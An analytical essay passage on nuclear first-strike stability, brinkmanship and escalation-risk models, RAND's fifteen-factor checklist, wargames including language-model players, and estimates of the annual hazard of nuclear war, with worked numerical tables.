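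Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos with three warheads each, that a warhead has a 60% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and that each side has 1,000 other targets, such as bases and industry. The first striker aims 2,100 warheads at the silos and 900 at the other targets. About 15% of the victim's missiles survive, and they send back some 440 warheads. If each missile has only one warhead, the attacker uses 250 against silos and 750 against other targets, and nearly 800 come back. The table gives the results from Canavan's formulas with *L* = 1, along with a third force whose 3,000 warheads the other side can't find:

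| Force on each side | Damage to first striker | Damage to side struck first | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 silo missiles, three warheads each | 35% | 59% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 silo missiles, one warhead each | 55% | 53% | 1.0 |
| 3,000 warheads that cannot be attacked | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |

A missile with three warheads is a tempting target because one successful hit destroys all three. If each missile carries only one warhead, the attacker uses at least as many warheads as it destroys. The last two pairs of forces have the same index, although a war between the last pair would be far worse. The index measures only the temptation to strike first, so a government choosing a force also has to consider how much damage a war would do.

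Kent applied this reasoning to the American decision to put 50 M-X missiles, each with ten warheads, in silos. In a 2008 RAND memoir, he recalled that the plan reduced first-strike stability by concentrating more of U.S. nuclear capability in a few places. At two attacking warheads per silo, the Soviet Union could threaten all 500 American warheads with 100 of its own. It would have needed 1,000 to threaten 500 single-warhead missiles. Kent called the official paper defending the plan a masterpiece for its purpose of finding a politically acceptable rationale.

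Missile defences can have a similar effect. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide defence built by either superpower in competition with the other's offensive forces generally erodes first-strike stability. If both sides in the three-warhead example can stop 300 incoming warheads, the damage falls from 35% to 13% for the first striker and from 59% to 45% for the victim. But the defence stops only a third of the first strike and more than two-thirds of the weaker retaliation, so the index falls from about 0.6 to 0.5. Defences therefore make pre-emption more tempting even though they make war less destructive, much as the new weapon does in the critical-risk example.

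It is less clear whether cutting the number of missiles helps. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cuts alone did little for stability and could reduce it, because the type and basing of forces mattered more than their number. Canavan's results look more favourable to cuts. With only 100 three-warhead missiles on each side, his index is within about 10% of the index for single-warhead missiles.

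The disagreement depends partly on *L*. When *L* is 1, cutting the force from 1,000 three-warhead missiles to 100 raises the index from about 0.6 to 0.9, using Canavan's figures for how the attacker divides its warheads. When *L* is 0, meaning the leader cares only about damage to his own side, the index for the same attacks falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The favourable result when *L* is 1 comes mostly from the leader's frustration at being unable to do much damage with a small force. A leader who only wants to protect his country would still have good reason to go first, so Kent and colleagues' advice to combine cuts with better basing seems safer.

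Canavan also acknowledged that the choice of index is partly arbitrary. Using the difference between the two costs instead of their ratio usually gives similar results, but some Russian analyses used *C*₂ alone, which can give very different ones. Two governments that agree about what the weapons would do could therefore still disagree about which force is more stable. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (1995) complicates the analysis further by measuring the incentives of every major nuclear power in every possible coalition. Coalitions matter because a force that could survive an attack by one rival may not survive an attack by two.

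### The threat that leaves something to chance

If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither should want to start a nuclear war. That makes a threat to start one hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The American threat of a massive first strike lost credibility in this way as the Soviet Union acquired nuclear forces (The India Forum, 2025). Schelling offered an answer in a confidential 1959 paper for RAND. A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take a step that might lead to one, such as sending troops into a disputed city. Once the troops are there, a mistake, a panicked officer or a misread signal could start a nuclear war that no leader would order. Schelling compared this to rocking a boat, which puts everyone in it at risk, including the person rocking it.

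The political scientist Robert Powell turned the idea into formal models of *brinkmanship*, in which each side tries to make the other back down by raising a risk they share. Suppose a challenger and a defender both want a piece of territory. For each of them, giving in is worth 0, winning is worth *V*, and a nuclear war costs *N*. If a side expects its rival to give in after one more step, taking that step is worthwhile as long as the risk *r* of war satisfies

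(1 − *r*)*V* − *rN* > 0, or *r* < *V*/(*V* + *N*)

A side's *resolve* is the largest risk of nuclear war it will accept. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to the challenger and 25 to the defender, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 90 for the challenger and 100 for the defender. The challenger's resolve is then 10%, and the defender's is 20%.

If both knew these figures, there would be no contest. The challenger would see that the defender could always go further, and would give in before running any risk. But each side knows only its own resolve and suspects that the other may be close to giving in. The crisis might then go as follows:

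| Step | Risk of war in this step | Chance that war has begun by now |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger moves troops to the border | 2% | 2.0% |
| Defender puts its forces on alert | 4% | 5.9% |
| Challenger blockades the territory | 7% | 12.5% |
| Defender sends warships through the blockade | 12% | 23.0% |
| Challenger would have to run more than 12%, and gives in | – | 23.0% |

If both sides survive, the more resolute one wins. But the cumulative chance of war is 23%, more than either side would have accepted in a single step. Each side's decision was sensible at every stage because the risk it had already survived was in the past and it hoped one more escalation would be enough.

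If the defender thinks the challenger is only 50% likely to give in after the next step, and plans to give in itself otherwise, the largest risk worth running falls from 20% to about 11%. Both sides therefore act as if they had more resolve than they do when they overestimate their rival's weakness.

A leader can also bluff by running a risk to look more determined than he is. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) explains how this works in Powell's 2015 model, where the defender chooses how much nuclear risk a conventional war would carry. Choosing a high risk endangers the defender only if war breaks out, so an irresolute defender could copy a resolute one. A resolute defender can prove its resolve only by sometimes fighting. Powell also found that adding conventional forces to a conflict always raises the risk of nuclear escalation, which leads governments to hold back.

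### When the danger depends on how long the war lasts

Schram questioned the assumption that states set the level of nuclear risk directly. In his model, published in the journal *International Organization*, the risk builds up during a conventional war as warning systems fail, officers exceed their orders or attacks damage the rival's command network. A short war leaves less time for any of this to happen, and wars tend to be short when one side is much stronger.

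The defender first chooses how heavily to arm, and the choice sets its probability *q* of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to make a grab for something the defender wants to keep, and the defender decides whether to fight. If they fight, the war can end at any moment in a nuclear exchange, at a rate *n*, or in a conventional victory, at a rate α/[*q*(1 − *q*)]. Here α measures how quickly conventional wars are decided. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

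*n*/(*n* + α/[*q*(1 − *q*)])

With α = 1 and *n* = 0.02, the chance of a nuclear exchange is about 0.5% when the sides are evenly matched, and under 0.2% when the defender has a 10% or 90% chance of winning. As the defender grows stronger, a nuclear exchange becomes more likely until the sides are evenly matched, and then less likely.

Successful deterrence has two requirements. The defender must be strong enough to be willing to fight if challenged, and the challenger must expect to lose by fighting. If *v* is what the prize is worth to a side, *c* its running cost of conventional war and *N* its loss in a nuclear exchange, these requirements mean that *q* must be at least as high as both

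*q*<sub>D</sub> = 1 − α*v*<sub>D</sub>/(*c*<sub>D</sub> + *nN*<sub>D</sub>) and *q*<sub>C</sub> = α*v*<sub>C</sub>/(*c*<sub>C</sub> + *nN*<sub>C</sub>)

where D is the defender and C the challenger. The nuclear danger *n* makes war worse for both sides. It raises *q*<sub>D</sub>, because the defender now needs better odds before it will fight, and lowers *q*<sub>C</sub>, because the challenger is easier to put off. Whether the defender needs more or fewer conventional forces depends on which of the two levels is higher.

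In this invented example, α is 1, conventional war costs each side 10 per unit of time, and a nuclear exchange costs each side 100. The prize is worth 8 to the defender and 6 to the challenger when its value is high, and 4 and 3 when it is low:

| Value of the prize | Nuclear danger *n* | Defender will fight from | Challenger holds back from | Level needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
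| High | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Low | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Schram's first main result is that the effect of nuclear danger depends on how much both sides care about the prize. When both care a lot, the defender is sure to fight, and nuclear danger helps deter the challenger, so the defender can spend less on conventional forces. When both care less, it is unclear whether the defender will fight, and nuclear danger makes it more reluctant to, so it has to spend more to keep its threat believable. In that case, a defender that could reach a *q* of at most 0.65 could deter the challenger without the nuclear danger but not with it, and the challenger could take the prize unopposed.

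Schram's example of a high-value prize is West Germany, where nuclear danger probably let NATO manage with smaller armies than it would otherwise have needed. In Vietnam, his example of a lower-value prize, using tactical nuclear weapons would have raised the risk of a wider nuclear war, so the United States might have needed even more troops to remain willing to fight. He thinks this helps explain why President Eisenhower struggled to replace conventional forces with nuclear threats.

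The second main result is that nuclear danger can lead a defender preparing for war to use either more force or less. A defender that would already have been strong may add forces to win quickly, while one that would have been weak may commit less and lose quickly. When the sides are nearly equal, the effects are mixed. Powell's model predicts only restraint, which fits the limited war that India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999.

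Schram's main example of the opposite behaviour is Hungary in 1956. The Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops against the revolution and defeated it in eight days, despite the risk of a confrontation with the West. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans had perhaps not had time to intervene. Schram's other example is Kashmir in 2019, when India ended the region's autonomy and sent in at least 40,000 extra soldiers and police, leaving Pakistan few ways to respond. Both cases fit the model, but neither is strong evidence for it. As Schram acknowledges, a government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly, and nobody outside the Indian government knows what its leaders discussed. A better test would compare similar conflicts that differed mainly in their nuclear danger.

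In the model, greater nuclear danger leads to fewer conventional wars, partly because defenders deter more challenges and partly because they give in more often. Making nuclear command systems safer therefore reduces the danger within each war but may lead to more wars, and the effect on the annual hazard depends on both changes. In an extension of the model, defenders who can choose the level of nuclear danger sometimes prefer to reduce it, because that makes them more willing to fight and so better at deterring challenges. A resolute defender in Schram's model can also prove its resolve in peacetime by building more forces than an irresolute one would pay for, whereas Powell's defender had to go to war some of the time to do this.

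### Can leaders calculate, and can they control the risk?

All these models assume that leaders compare the consequences of their choices and pick the best. Ellsberg gave reasons to doubt this. American estimates of Soviet thinking might be wrong, conditions might change quickly, and an attack might come from impulse, poor coordination or a subordinate acting without permission. He argued that these dangers would be smaller if striking looked much worse than waiting, since leaders would then take more care to prevent mistakes. This is plausible for false alarms and loose procedures, which a government can correct in advance, but less convincing for panic.

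People often forget to allow for how rare an event is. If the leader whose radar detects 99% of attacks is frightened, he might take an alarm to mean that an attack is 99% certain instead of 67%. He would then strike with the old forces as well as the new weapon, even if the critical risk were 0.95. The only reliable protection against this error is for striking to be no better than waiting even when an attack is on its way. Forces that can survive any attack come closest to providing this protection, so doubts about rationality strengthen the case for them.

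A deeper problem for brinkmanship models is how much control they assume leaders have. The threat works because leaders can't fully control what happens after they take a dangerous step. If they could, they would stop short of nuclear war, and the rival would know it. But the models also have leaders choosing a 4% risk instead of a 7% one, which requires a good deal of control. The Cuban missile crisis suggests they may have little. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorisation from Moscow, which raised the risk of war in a way neither government had chosen.

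These errors add up. If the true risk at every step of the invented crisis were twice what the leaders believed, the chance of war by the end would be about 42% instead of 23%. The two sides may also disagree about the risk they share. A defender that thinks it has created a 12% chance of war puts little pressure on a challenger that thinks the chance is 1%, even though both face the actual risk.

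Schram avoids part of this difficulty, since the risk in his model comes from the war itself and no leader has to choose it. However, once the fighting starts, neither side can pull back or change its plans. Only the defender can arm, and Schram notes that some of his results may fail if the challenger can arm too. The model also does not apply when a country's survival is at stake, or to crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, where the nuclear danger arose without a conventional war.

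The model's most important assumption is that a large, decisive force doesn't make each day of war more dangerous. Schram suggests that later models should examine cases where it does. A heavy opening attack might hit the rival's command network or make the rival fear for its nuclear forces, and Schram describes both as routes to nuclear war. In the numerical example, a defender with a 90% chance of winning has a safer war than an evenly matched one only if its way of fighting keeps the daily nuclear danger below about 2.8 times the evenly matched defender's. Ellsberg said that a framework like his was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". For a government considering a quick, overwhelming deployment, the useful questions are what its forces would have to attack to win quickly and whether the rival could mistake those attacks for the start of a nuclear first strike.

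## How do planners judge the escalation risk of a particular option?

A planner advising on a new weapon or deployment rarely knows the rival's critical risk or how much the rival values the status quo. She can still ask what about the option would alarm the rival, and whether it would come at a dangerous moment. A checklist helps her ask the same questions about every option. She can also have people act out a crisis and watch what they do.

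### RAND's fifteen factors

Two US Army commands, one responsible for the Pacific and the other for space and missile defence, asked RAND for a tool to assess the escalation risk of American policy options. Mazarr and colleagues finished the research in July 2023, and the Army approved it in May 2025 after a security review.

An older approach is the "ladder of escalation" that the American strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. It had 44 rungs, most of which involved nuclear weapons. Mazarr and colleagues object that two governments may not see the same rungs, or agree on which one they have reached. The image also makes escalation look easy to control, since people climb ladders deliberately.

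Their own list draws on earlier research, six historical cases, a survey of new technologies such as cyber weapons, and Chinese and Russian writing on escalation. They discussed drafts with other RAND specialists and with the Army, tried the list on some possible policies, and made small final changes. The table gives their main findings from the six cases:

| Case | What increased the danger | What limited it |
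|---|---|---|
| Suez crisis, 1956 | Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt against American wishes, and Soviet leaders hinted at nuclear strikes | Neither superpower had vital interests at stake |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Soviet missiles close to the United States seemed to upset the nuclear balance | Few third parties took part, and a diplomatic settlement met some Soviet goals |
| Vietnam War | Several governments had competing aims | The United States and China told each other their limits |
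| Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | The superpowers could not fully control their allies, and the United States took a Soviet bluff seriously | Relations between the superpowers had recently improved |
| Soviet war in Afghanistan, 1979–89 | American anti-aircraft missiles killed Soviet personnel | The Soviet Union limited its troop numbers and banned raids into Pakistan |
| American destruction of a satellite, 2008 | China and Russia saw that the interceptor could hit satellites | The United States explained the operation publicly |

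During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States imposed only a limited blockade and Soviet ships respected it, but neither government took the other's restraint as a sign that it was open to a settlement. In Afghanistan, some American agencies feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate for the weapons sent to the insurgents. When the insurgents' anti-aircraft missiles began to bring down Soviet aircraft, the Soviet air force changed how it flew rather than retaliating.

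Mazarr and colleagues chose six leading examples of escalation risk that involved the United States and that historians had studied well. They acknowledge that nobody can show these cases to be representative. None led to a war between the United States and another great power, so researchers can use them to study what puts pressure on governments, but not how often that pressure ends in such a war. Estimating that frequency would also require studying crises that did end in one and deployments that alarmed nobody.

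### Applying the list to an anti-satellite weapon

Suppose a state is considering a ground-launched missile that can destroy satellites in low orbits. Its alternative is to build spare communications satellites, which it could launch if its rival destroyed those in orbit. The two countries have been hostile for decades but are not in a crisis. The rival can jam satellites but has never tested a missile that destroys them.

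The questions below paraphrase the 15 factors, in their original five groups. The answers are for the invented case:

| Group | Factor | Anti-satellite missile | Spare satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical context | 1. Is the rivalry persistently intense? | Yes | Yes |
| | 2. Is the rival in a crisis or conflict now? | No | No |
| | 3. Does the situation put credibility or domestic politics at stake? | Possibly | Possibly |
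| | 4. Are third parties making matters worse? | No | No |
| | 5. Does the option go well beyond a response in kind? | Yes | No |
| Threat the rival sees | 6. Does it increase the overall threat to the rival? | Yes | No |
| | 7. Does it suggest a willingness to attack pre-emptively? | Yes | No |
| | 8. Does it threaten very sensitive targets, such as command systems? | Yes | No |
| | 9. Could it help to disarm the rival, alone or with other weapons? | Possibly | No |
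| Rival's interests | 10. Does it touch on something important to the rival? | Yes | Yes |
| | 11. Would it cause casualties that create pressure to escalate? | No | No |
| Room for a settlement | 12. Does it belong to a wider plan that would leave the rival unable to reach its goals without escalating? | Possibly | Possibly |
| | 13. Does it suggest less willingness to compromise? | Possibly | No |
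| | 14. Could it lead to inadvertent escalation? | Yes | Possibly |
| Interaction | 15. Would it upset the nuclear balance? | Possibly | No |

The missile gets seven "yes" answers and five "possibly" answers, while the spare satellites get two "yes" and three "possibly". The satellites still carry some risk, because if the state launched replacements during a war, the rival might mistake the rockets for an attack.

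The answers to questions 9 and 15 depend on which satellites the missile can reach. A nuclear power uses some of its satellites to detect missile launches. If it lost them, it might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. Mazarr and colleagues point out that a 2020 Russian decree listed attacks that would undermine Russia's nuclear retaliation among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and they think this covers parts of its early-warning system. Most early-warning satellites orbit far above the reach of the missile in the example. The rival could still worry that a longer-range version would follow, so the state might choose a design whose range it could not easily extend.

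Planners probably get the most from the list by asking whether a change to the weapon, its testing or its timing would alter the alarming answers. For instance, the state could aim its test at an empty point in space to avoid creating debris, and could postpone the test if a crisis began.

Explaining the weapon publicly may do less good. In 2008 the US Navy used a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failed American spy satellite that was falling towards Earth with a full tank of toxic fuel. The government had announced the operation and its purpose beforehand, but China and Russia still called it a response to China's 2007 anti-satellite test, and both continued to develop and test anti-satellite weapons in the following years. Mazarr and colleagues can't rule out that the two countries were using the American operation to justify programmes they already had, so the case is weak evidence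 that it caused the later tests. The case more strongly supports the idea that a public explanation may fail to convince a rival that is suspicious or gains from appearing so.

Question 14 is the hardest to answer honestly. A planner who asks whether her own proposal might lead to inadvertent escalation is looking for something she has, by definition, overlooked. Someone who had no part in the proposal and knows the rival well is more likely to find it.

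### Weights, and why there is no single score

Mazarr and colleagues write that some factors seem especially decisive and that their framework gives these added weight. But neither their table of factors nor the chapter that explains it includes the weights. Their assessments of real options went only to the Army. Other planners can use the list of questions but can't reproduce the scoring.

The missing weights could change a ranking. Suppose sending warships close to the rival's coast gets a "yes" on factors 5, 6, 10 and 13, while secretly breaking into the computers that control the rival's nuclear forces gets a "yes" on 8, 9 and 15. If every factor counts equally, the ships look riskier by four to three. If factors 9 and 15 count double, the break-in looks riskier by five to four. The second ranking seems more sensible, but a planner would have to justify the weights before others should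 rely on it.

Adding up the answers can also count the same fear several times. If the rival worries only that the missile would blind it before a nuclear attack, the answers to questions 7, 8, 9 and 15 will all be alarming. An option that frightened the rival in two unrelated ways might score lower.

Mazarr and colleagues offer the list to give a broad picture of an option and start a discussion, not to predict what a rival will do. They are right that a total of 7 or 12 would look more exact than it is. But a planner who recommends the missile has still judged that its benefits are worth the extra danger. She could give her estimate of that danger as a range, for instance a change in the annual hazard of between −0.1 and +0.3 percentage points. Others could then see and dispute her assumptions more easily than if she called the risk "moderate".

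### The rivalry and the option

Factors 1 to 4 describe the situation the state faces, so the answers are the same for the missile and the spare satellites. Factor 5 belongs to the same group, but its answer depends on the option. The answers for the remaining ten also depend at least partly on the option.

The shared factors matter for the ranking only if they change the effects of the options by different amounts. Suppose that the annual hazard is 0.50% without the missile. Building it deters some attacks, which lowers the hazard by 0.10 percentage points, and alarms the rival, which raises it by 0.05. The table shows what happens to these invented figures when the rivalry changes:

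| State of the rivalry | Annual hazard without the missile | Annual hazard with the missile |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| More dangerous by a full point whatever the state does | 1.50% | 1.45% |
| Missile alarms the rival four times as much | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| Missile alarms and deters the rival four times as much | 0.50% | 0.30% |

As with the silos and submarines, a danger that both options share does not change their ranking. If a crisis makes the rival much more suspicious of the missile but no easier to deter, the state should not build it. If the crisis magnifies suspicion and deterrence equally, the case for building the missile gets stronger.

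A planner should therefore assess how the crisis changes the risk of each option rather than mark them all as riskier, because research on the psychology of crises gives some reason to expect uneven effects. Mazarr and colleagues report that leaders who feel an intense threat tend to consider less information and react more emotionally, and that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A rival may react much more strongly to a missile that threatens its satellites if it thinks it is about to lose them than if it learns about the missile in a quiet year.

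### When a provocative step makes war less likely

Nearly all of the 15 questions are about what might provoke the rival. Mazarr and colleagues warn that an option can meet several of the criteria and still reduce the danger by deterring the rival from acting at all. They give the example of an increase in American forces in Europe, which would meet several criteria. But they see reason to believe that it would help to calm parts of the confrontation by ruling out Russian aggression. They leave the analyst to judge the deterrent effect separately in each case.

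Doing nothing will usually score well on a list of provocations, even when holding back would tempt the rival to attack. A planner who relied on the list alone would therefore be biased towards restraint and underestimate the danger from an aggressive rival. She could correct for this by also asking whether the option makes an attack less likely to succeed, whether the rival would believe the threat behind it, and what the rival might try if the state did not go ahead.

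In the Europe example, the escalation risk also depends on what kind of forces the state sends and where it puts them. Infantry that could slow an invasion should alarm a fearful rival much less than long-range missiles that could hit its command posts. Both count as an "increase in forces", so the planner needs to assess the specific deployment rather than the general policy.

### How China reacts to American military activities

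A parallel RAND project for the US Air Force looked at a single rival. Frederick, Gunness and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Escalation While Competing Effectively in the Indo-Pacific*, identified the main influences on how China reacts to American military activities. Six Chinese perceptions matter most:

- the military threat from the United States, its allies and its partners
- how hostile their intentions are
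- threats to the legitimacy of China's regime
- threats to China's economic development
- threats to its influence in the region
- how committed the United States is to defending its allies and partners

Mazarr and colleagues compared the two frameworks and found that the essential drivers of escalation were consistent. Their own list of 15 factors covers more circumstances, such as whether a crisis is under way. The list for China includes economic development and the regime's legitimacy, which the 15 factors cover only indirectly. The China list also comes closer to including deterrence, because a stronger American commitment to an ally could make China more cautious as well as more resentful.

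Frederick and colleagues then considered how these perceptions depend on where an activity takes place, which ally is involved, what the forces can do and how much publicity the activity gets. China assumes that most American military activity in the region is hostile, so a planner needs to predict how strongly it will react, not just whether it will object.

They found that the activities that worry China most do not always produce the most aggressive immediate response. China may use economic pressure or inducements instead of a military response, or combine them. A companion report, *Anticipating Chinese Reactions to U.S. Posture Enhancements* (2022), adds that China considers its leverage over the country hosting the American forces. In it, Gunness, Frederick and colleagues also warn that the visible reaction may come before slower and more important changes, such as military reforms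 and investment. A planner who waited a month and saw only an angry statement could conclude too early that a deployment had done no harm.

Frederick and colleagues identified only a few clear "redlines" (limits that, if crossed, are likely to provoke China's most aggressive responses). They concern Taiwan and weapons that threaten China's command systems, nuclear forces or leadership, but the capabilities and locations most useful for defending Taiwan are often close to these limits. Gunness and colleagues see more promise in short- to medium-range surveillance equipment that helps neighbouring countries detect Chinese forces in disputed areas. They think this equipment is likely, in most locations, to combine the greatest deterrent value with the lowest chance of an aggressive response in the near term.

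Frederick and colleagues recommend strengthening Taiwan's defences through many smaller, less risky activities, which would avoid giving China one dramatic event to react to. But Mazarr and colleagues point out that a series of steps that each look minor can also lead to escalation, and that a gradual build-up of missiles can eventually make a rival fear for its survival. Planners can follow both pieces of advice only if they assess the whole series as well as each step, because ten small deployments could each pass the checklist but fail it when taken together.

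### Five strategies from one set of questions

Even planners who ask the same questions can give very different advice. For *Project Atom 2025* by Williams, Albertson and colleagues, CSIS asked five specialists to write competing American strategies for managing escalation with China. All five covered the stakes, the escalation risks, and the useful military and diplomatic tools. They also worked from the same assumptions about the next five years, including that China would keep rejecting arms control talks.

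The editors, Williams, MacKenzie and Tiedens (2025), report broad agreement about what each government wants and that Taiwan is the most dangerous flashpoint. Nearly all of the five consider deterrence the best way to manage escalation. They disagree about how a war might start and what would prevent it from becoming worse:

| Author | Routes to conflict | Military tools | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
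| Mike Albertson | Nine, including a trade war that turns violent | Options at every level of conflict, including new nuclear weapons for use in the region | Prepare ways out of the likeliest crises in advance |
| Matthew Costlow | Mainly considers Taiwan | Regional nuclear weapons have a significant role | Doubtful; large economic sanctions may work better |
| Adam Mount | Only two risk a general war or a nuclear crisis: Taiwan and a Korean war that draws in China | Warns against relying more on nuclear weapons | Each side can state its nuclear limits publicly without a treaty |
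| Kori Schake | Four, including an accidental clash | A larger nuclear force, shared with allies | Doubtful; work with allies instead |
| Rebecca Shrimpton | Adds cyberattacks and foreign interference | Existing nuclear forces, precision weapons and missile defences | Keep trying to open crisis communications |

The sharpest disagreement is over regional nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range or lower yield than those meant for attacks on an enemy's homeland. Supporters argue that China might use a small nuclear weapon if it believed the United States had only a suicidal reply. Mount fears that more regional weapons would make crises less stable and start an expensive arms race. He also thinks they would be militarily ineffective and make American deterrence less credible.

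The 15 factors would not settle whether new nuclear weapons near China would deter more than they provoke. Several of the questions would have alarming answers, but the weapons' supporters could accept them all without changing their minds. The two sides need evidence on why China would use a nuclear weapon first. The new weapons should help if China would do so because it expected no matching reply, but they could make matters worse if it would do so because it feared losing its own nuclear forces.

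Williams and colleagues lean towards the supporters. They conclude that the United States will need to rely more on nuclear deterrence, at least in the short term, because it lacks the munitions and industrial capacity for a long conventional war. The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman supported the project, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. The shortage is also a reason to buy more munitions, as Williams and colleagues recommend, although they note that new factories and production lines can take two years or longer.

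In his chapter, Albertson quotes a rule that the strategist Donald Brennan proposed more than 60 years ago. An arms control agreement is worthwhile if it reduces the hazards of existing policies by more than the risk it introduces. A planner has to make the same comparison for a weapon, which can fail because the other side panics rather than cheats, as it might on an agreement.

### What wargames add

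In a wargame or tabletop exercise, people play governments or commanders and respond to a developing crisis. A team playing the rival can notice a threat that the planner missed or choose a reply she had not listed. The organisers can then ask the players why they acted as they did. This makes games a good way to study inadvertent escalation.

War games have drawn attention to some dangers that a checklist could miss. Williams and colleagues describe a 2024 CSIS game in which China used nuclear weapons against American and Taiwanese forces when its invasion of Taiwan was failing. American success helped create this danger, so a planner who asked only which weapons would help win the war would have missed it.

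The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American research organisation, reported similar pressures from a tabletop exercise about Taiwan. It concluded that a high-intensity war would create compelling pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, both from a Chinese invasion and especially from an American-led defence of the island. It also found that the two sides could keep nuclear escalation below a large-scale strategic exchange, and that the United States would be short of precision munitions and regional nuclear weapons.

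Heritage calls this "strong directional evidence". That is reasonable for the claim that such pressures exist, since one believable example is enough to show that something can happen. It is too strong for the claim that nuclear war would stay limited, because the danger depends on how often real governments would fail to stop, and a game in which the players stop shows only that stopping is possible.

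Results from other games differ on basic points. Williams and colleagues count at least 20 major reports since 2020 on possible conflicts between the United States and China. Results from one set of CSIS games suggested that the United States should act decisively to avoid a long war, while in a 2022 game at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), neither side could win decisively in the first week. The games used different rules and assumptions, so the designers' choices may explain the difference as much as the players' choices do.

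### Why a few games cannot give a probability

CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), a study of nuclear escalation in a long war over Taiwan, drew on two tabletop exercises and other research. Playing a scenario twice gives only a rough estimate of how often players would use nuclear weapons. If the true rate were 78%, both plays would still end without nuclear use about one time in 20. If it were 22%, players would use nuclear weapons in both plays, also about one time in 20.

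Running more games reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If players use nuclear weapons in 5 games out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 49%. Comparing two options takes even more games. If one leads to nuclear use in 10% of games and the other in 20%, the organisers need about 200 games of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could afford that many, and the organisers would soon run out of experts who had not already played.

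Even 400 games would measure only what these players do in this scenario. The players are not national leaders, know that nobody will die, and may behave more boldly or more carefully than a real government would. Albertson observes that money and participants are scarce, so designers also tend to push exercises towards escalation to cover more hard problems. He would like to see games in which players get stuck for several rounds and have to find a way out, because real wars may also stall.

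A war game that begins with an invasion also doesn't show how likely the invasion was. Suppose that without a certain weapon there is a 1% chance of war each year and a 20% chance that a war becomes nuclear. With the weapon, the chance of war falls to 0.5%, but the chance that it becomes nuclear rises to 30%. The weapon therefore lowers the annual chance of nuclear war from 0.20% to 0.15%, but players who start in the middle of the war will find it more dangerous. To compare the two options fairly, the organisers would have to start some games in peacetime, and most of those games would probably be uneventful.

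### Computer models and language models as players

An analyst can replay a crisis far more often on a computer than with people, and can change one assumption at a time to see what follows, which is almost impossible with human teams. RAND's ROMANCER, a set of software tools for assessing the risk of nuclear escalation, is meant to make the analysis of leaders' decisions structured and repeatable. It focuses less on the details of military operations than the 1970s RAND model that inspired it, and more on how decision-makers think.

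Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play the parts of governments. An analyst gives the model a description of the crisis, asks it to choose an action for each side, tells it the results, and repeats. She could run the scenario 1,000 times. If nuclear weapons appeared in 300 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be only about 27% to 33%.

The narrow range applies to the language model and the instructions it received. It does not show how closely the model's choices resemble those of a government. A model trained on public writing about strategy may also repeat that writing's assumptions, in which case its agreement with the experts is not independent evidence that they are right. A simple check is to reword the scenario without changing its facts. If the share of nuclear runs then moves from 30% to 60%, the original figure depended more on the wording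 than on the crisis.

Comparing the model with people is more informative, provided that both play the same scenario under the same rules. Planners most need to know whether a change in the option makes both escalate more or both escalate less. Similar averages are not enough, because a model could start as many wars as human players do but for different reasons. If the model uses nuclear weapons 15 percentage points too often whichever weapon the state builds, the difference between two weapons may still be about right. But if it overreacts specifically to threats against satellites, it will make the anti-satellite missile look riskier than it is.

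Human players are an imperfect standard too, since nobody has watched a real government decide whether to answer a nuclear strike with one of its own. Language models are probably most useful as a cheap way to search many versions of a crisis for unexpected moves. Specialists on the rival can then judge whether its government might make those moves, and human teams can play out the few versions that seem most worrying.

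## How likely is war over years of rivalry, and how firmly is that known?

Estimates of the annual hazard of nuclear war run from less than 0.01% to several percent. The gap looks small for any one year, but it grows over a long rivalry:

| Annual hazard | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
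| 3% | 26% | 46% | 78% | 95% |

Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University course handout, compares the risk in the 1% row to that of skydiving. Skydiving kills about one person in every 100,000 jumps, so a 1% risk of death each year is equivalent to jumping about three times a day.

The risk of war can vary from year to year. Forty-nine years at 0.5% and one year at 25% give a total risk of 41%, close to the 39% from 50 years at a steady 1%. People living through the calm years would have little sign of the larger risk. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman suggests that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence.

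### What the absence of nuclear war shows

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. Rival states have therefore had nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war.

If the hazard had been constant and the years independent, the chance of such a quiet record would be (1 − *h*)^77. That is 93% for a hazard of 0.1%, 46% for 1% and 21% for 2%. It falls to 5% at about 3.8%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. There is no useful lower bound, because a hazard of zero fits the record perfectly. The record is also weak evidence for choosing among the values in between, since it is only twice as likely under a hazard of 0.1% as under 1%.

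To get a single figure, an analyst has to add a starting assumption. If she treats every annual risk of war from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, 77 quiet years give an average estimate of 1.3%. With another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, the same 77 years give 0.6%.

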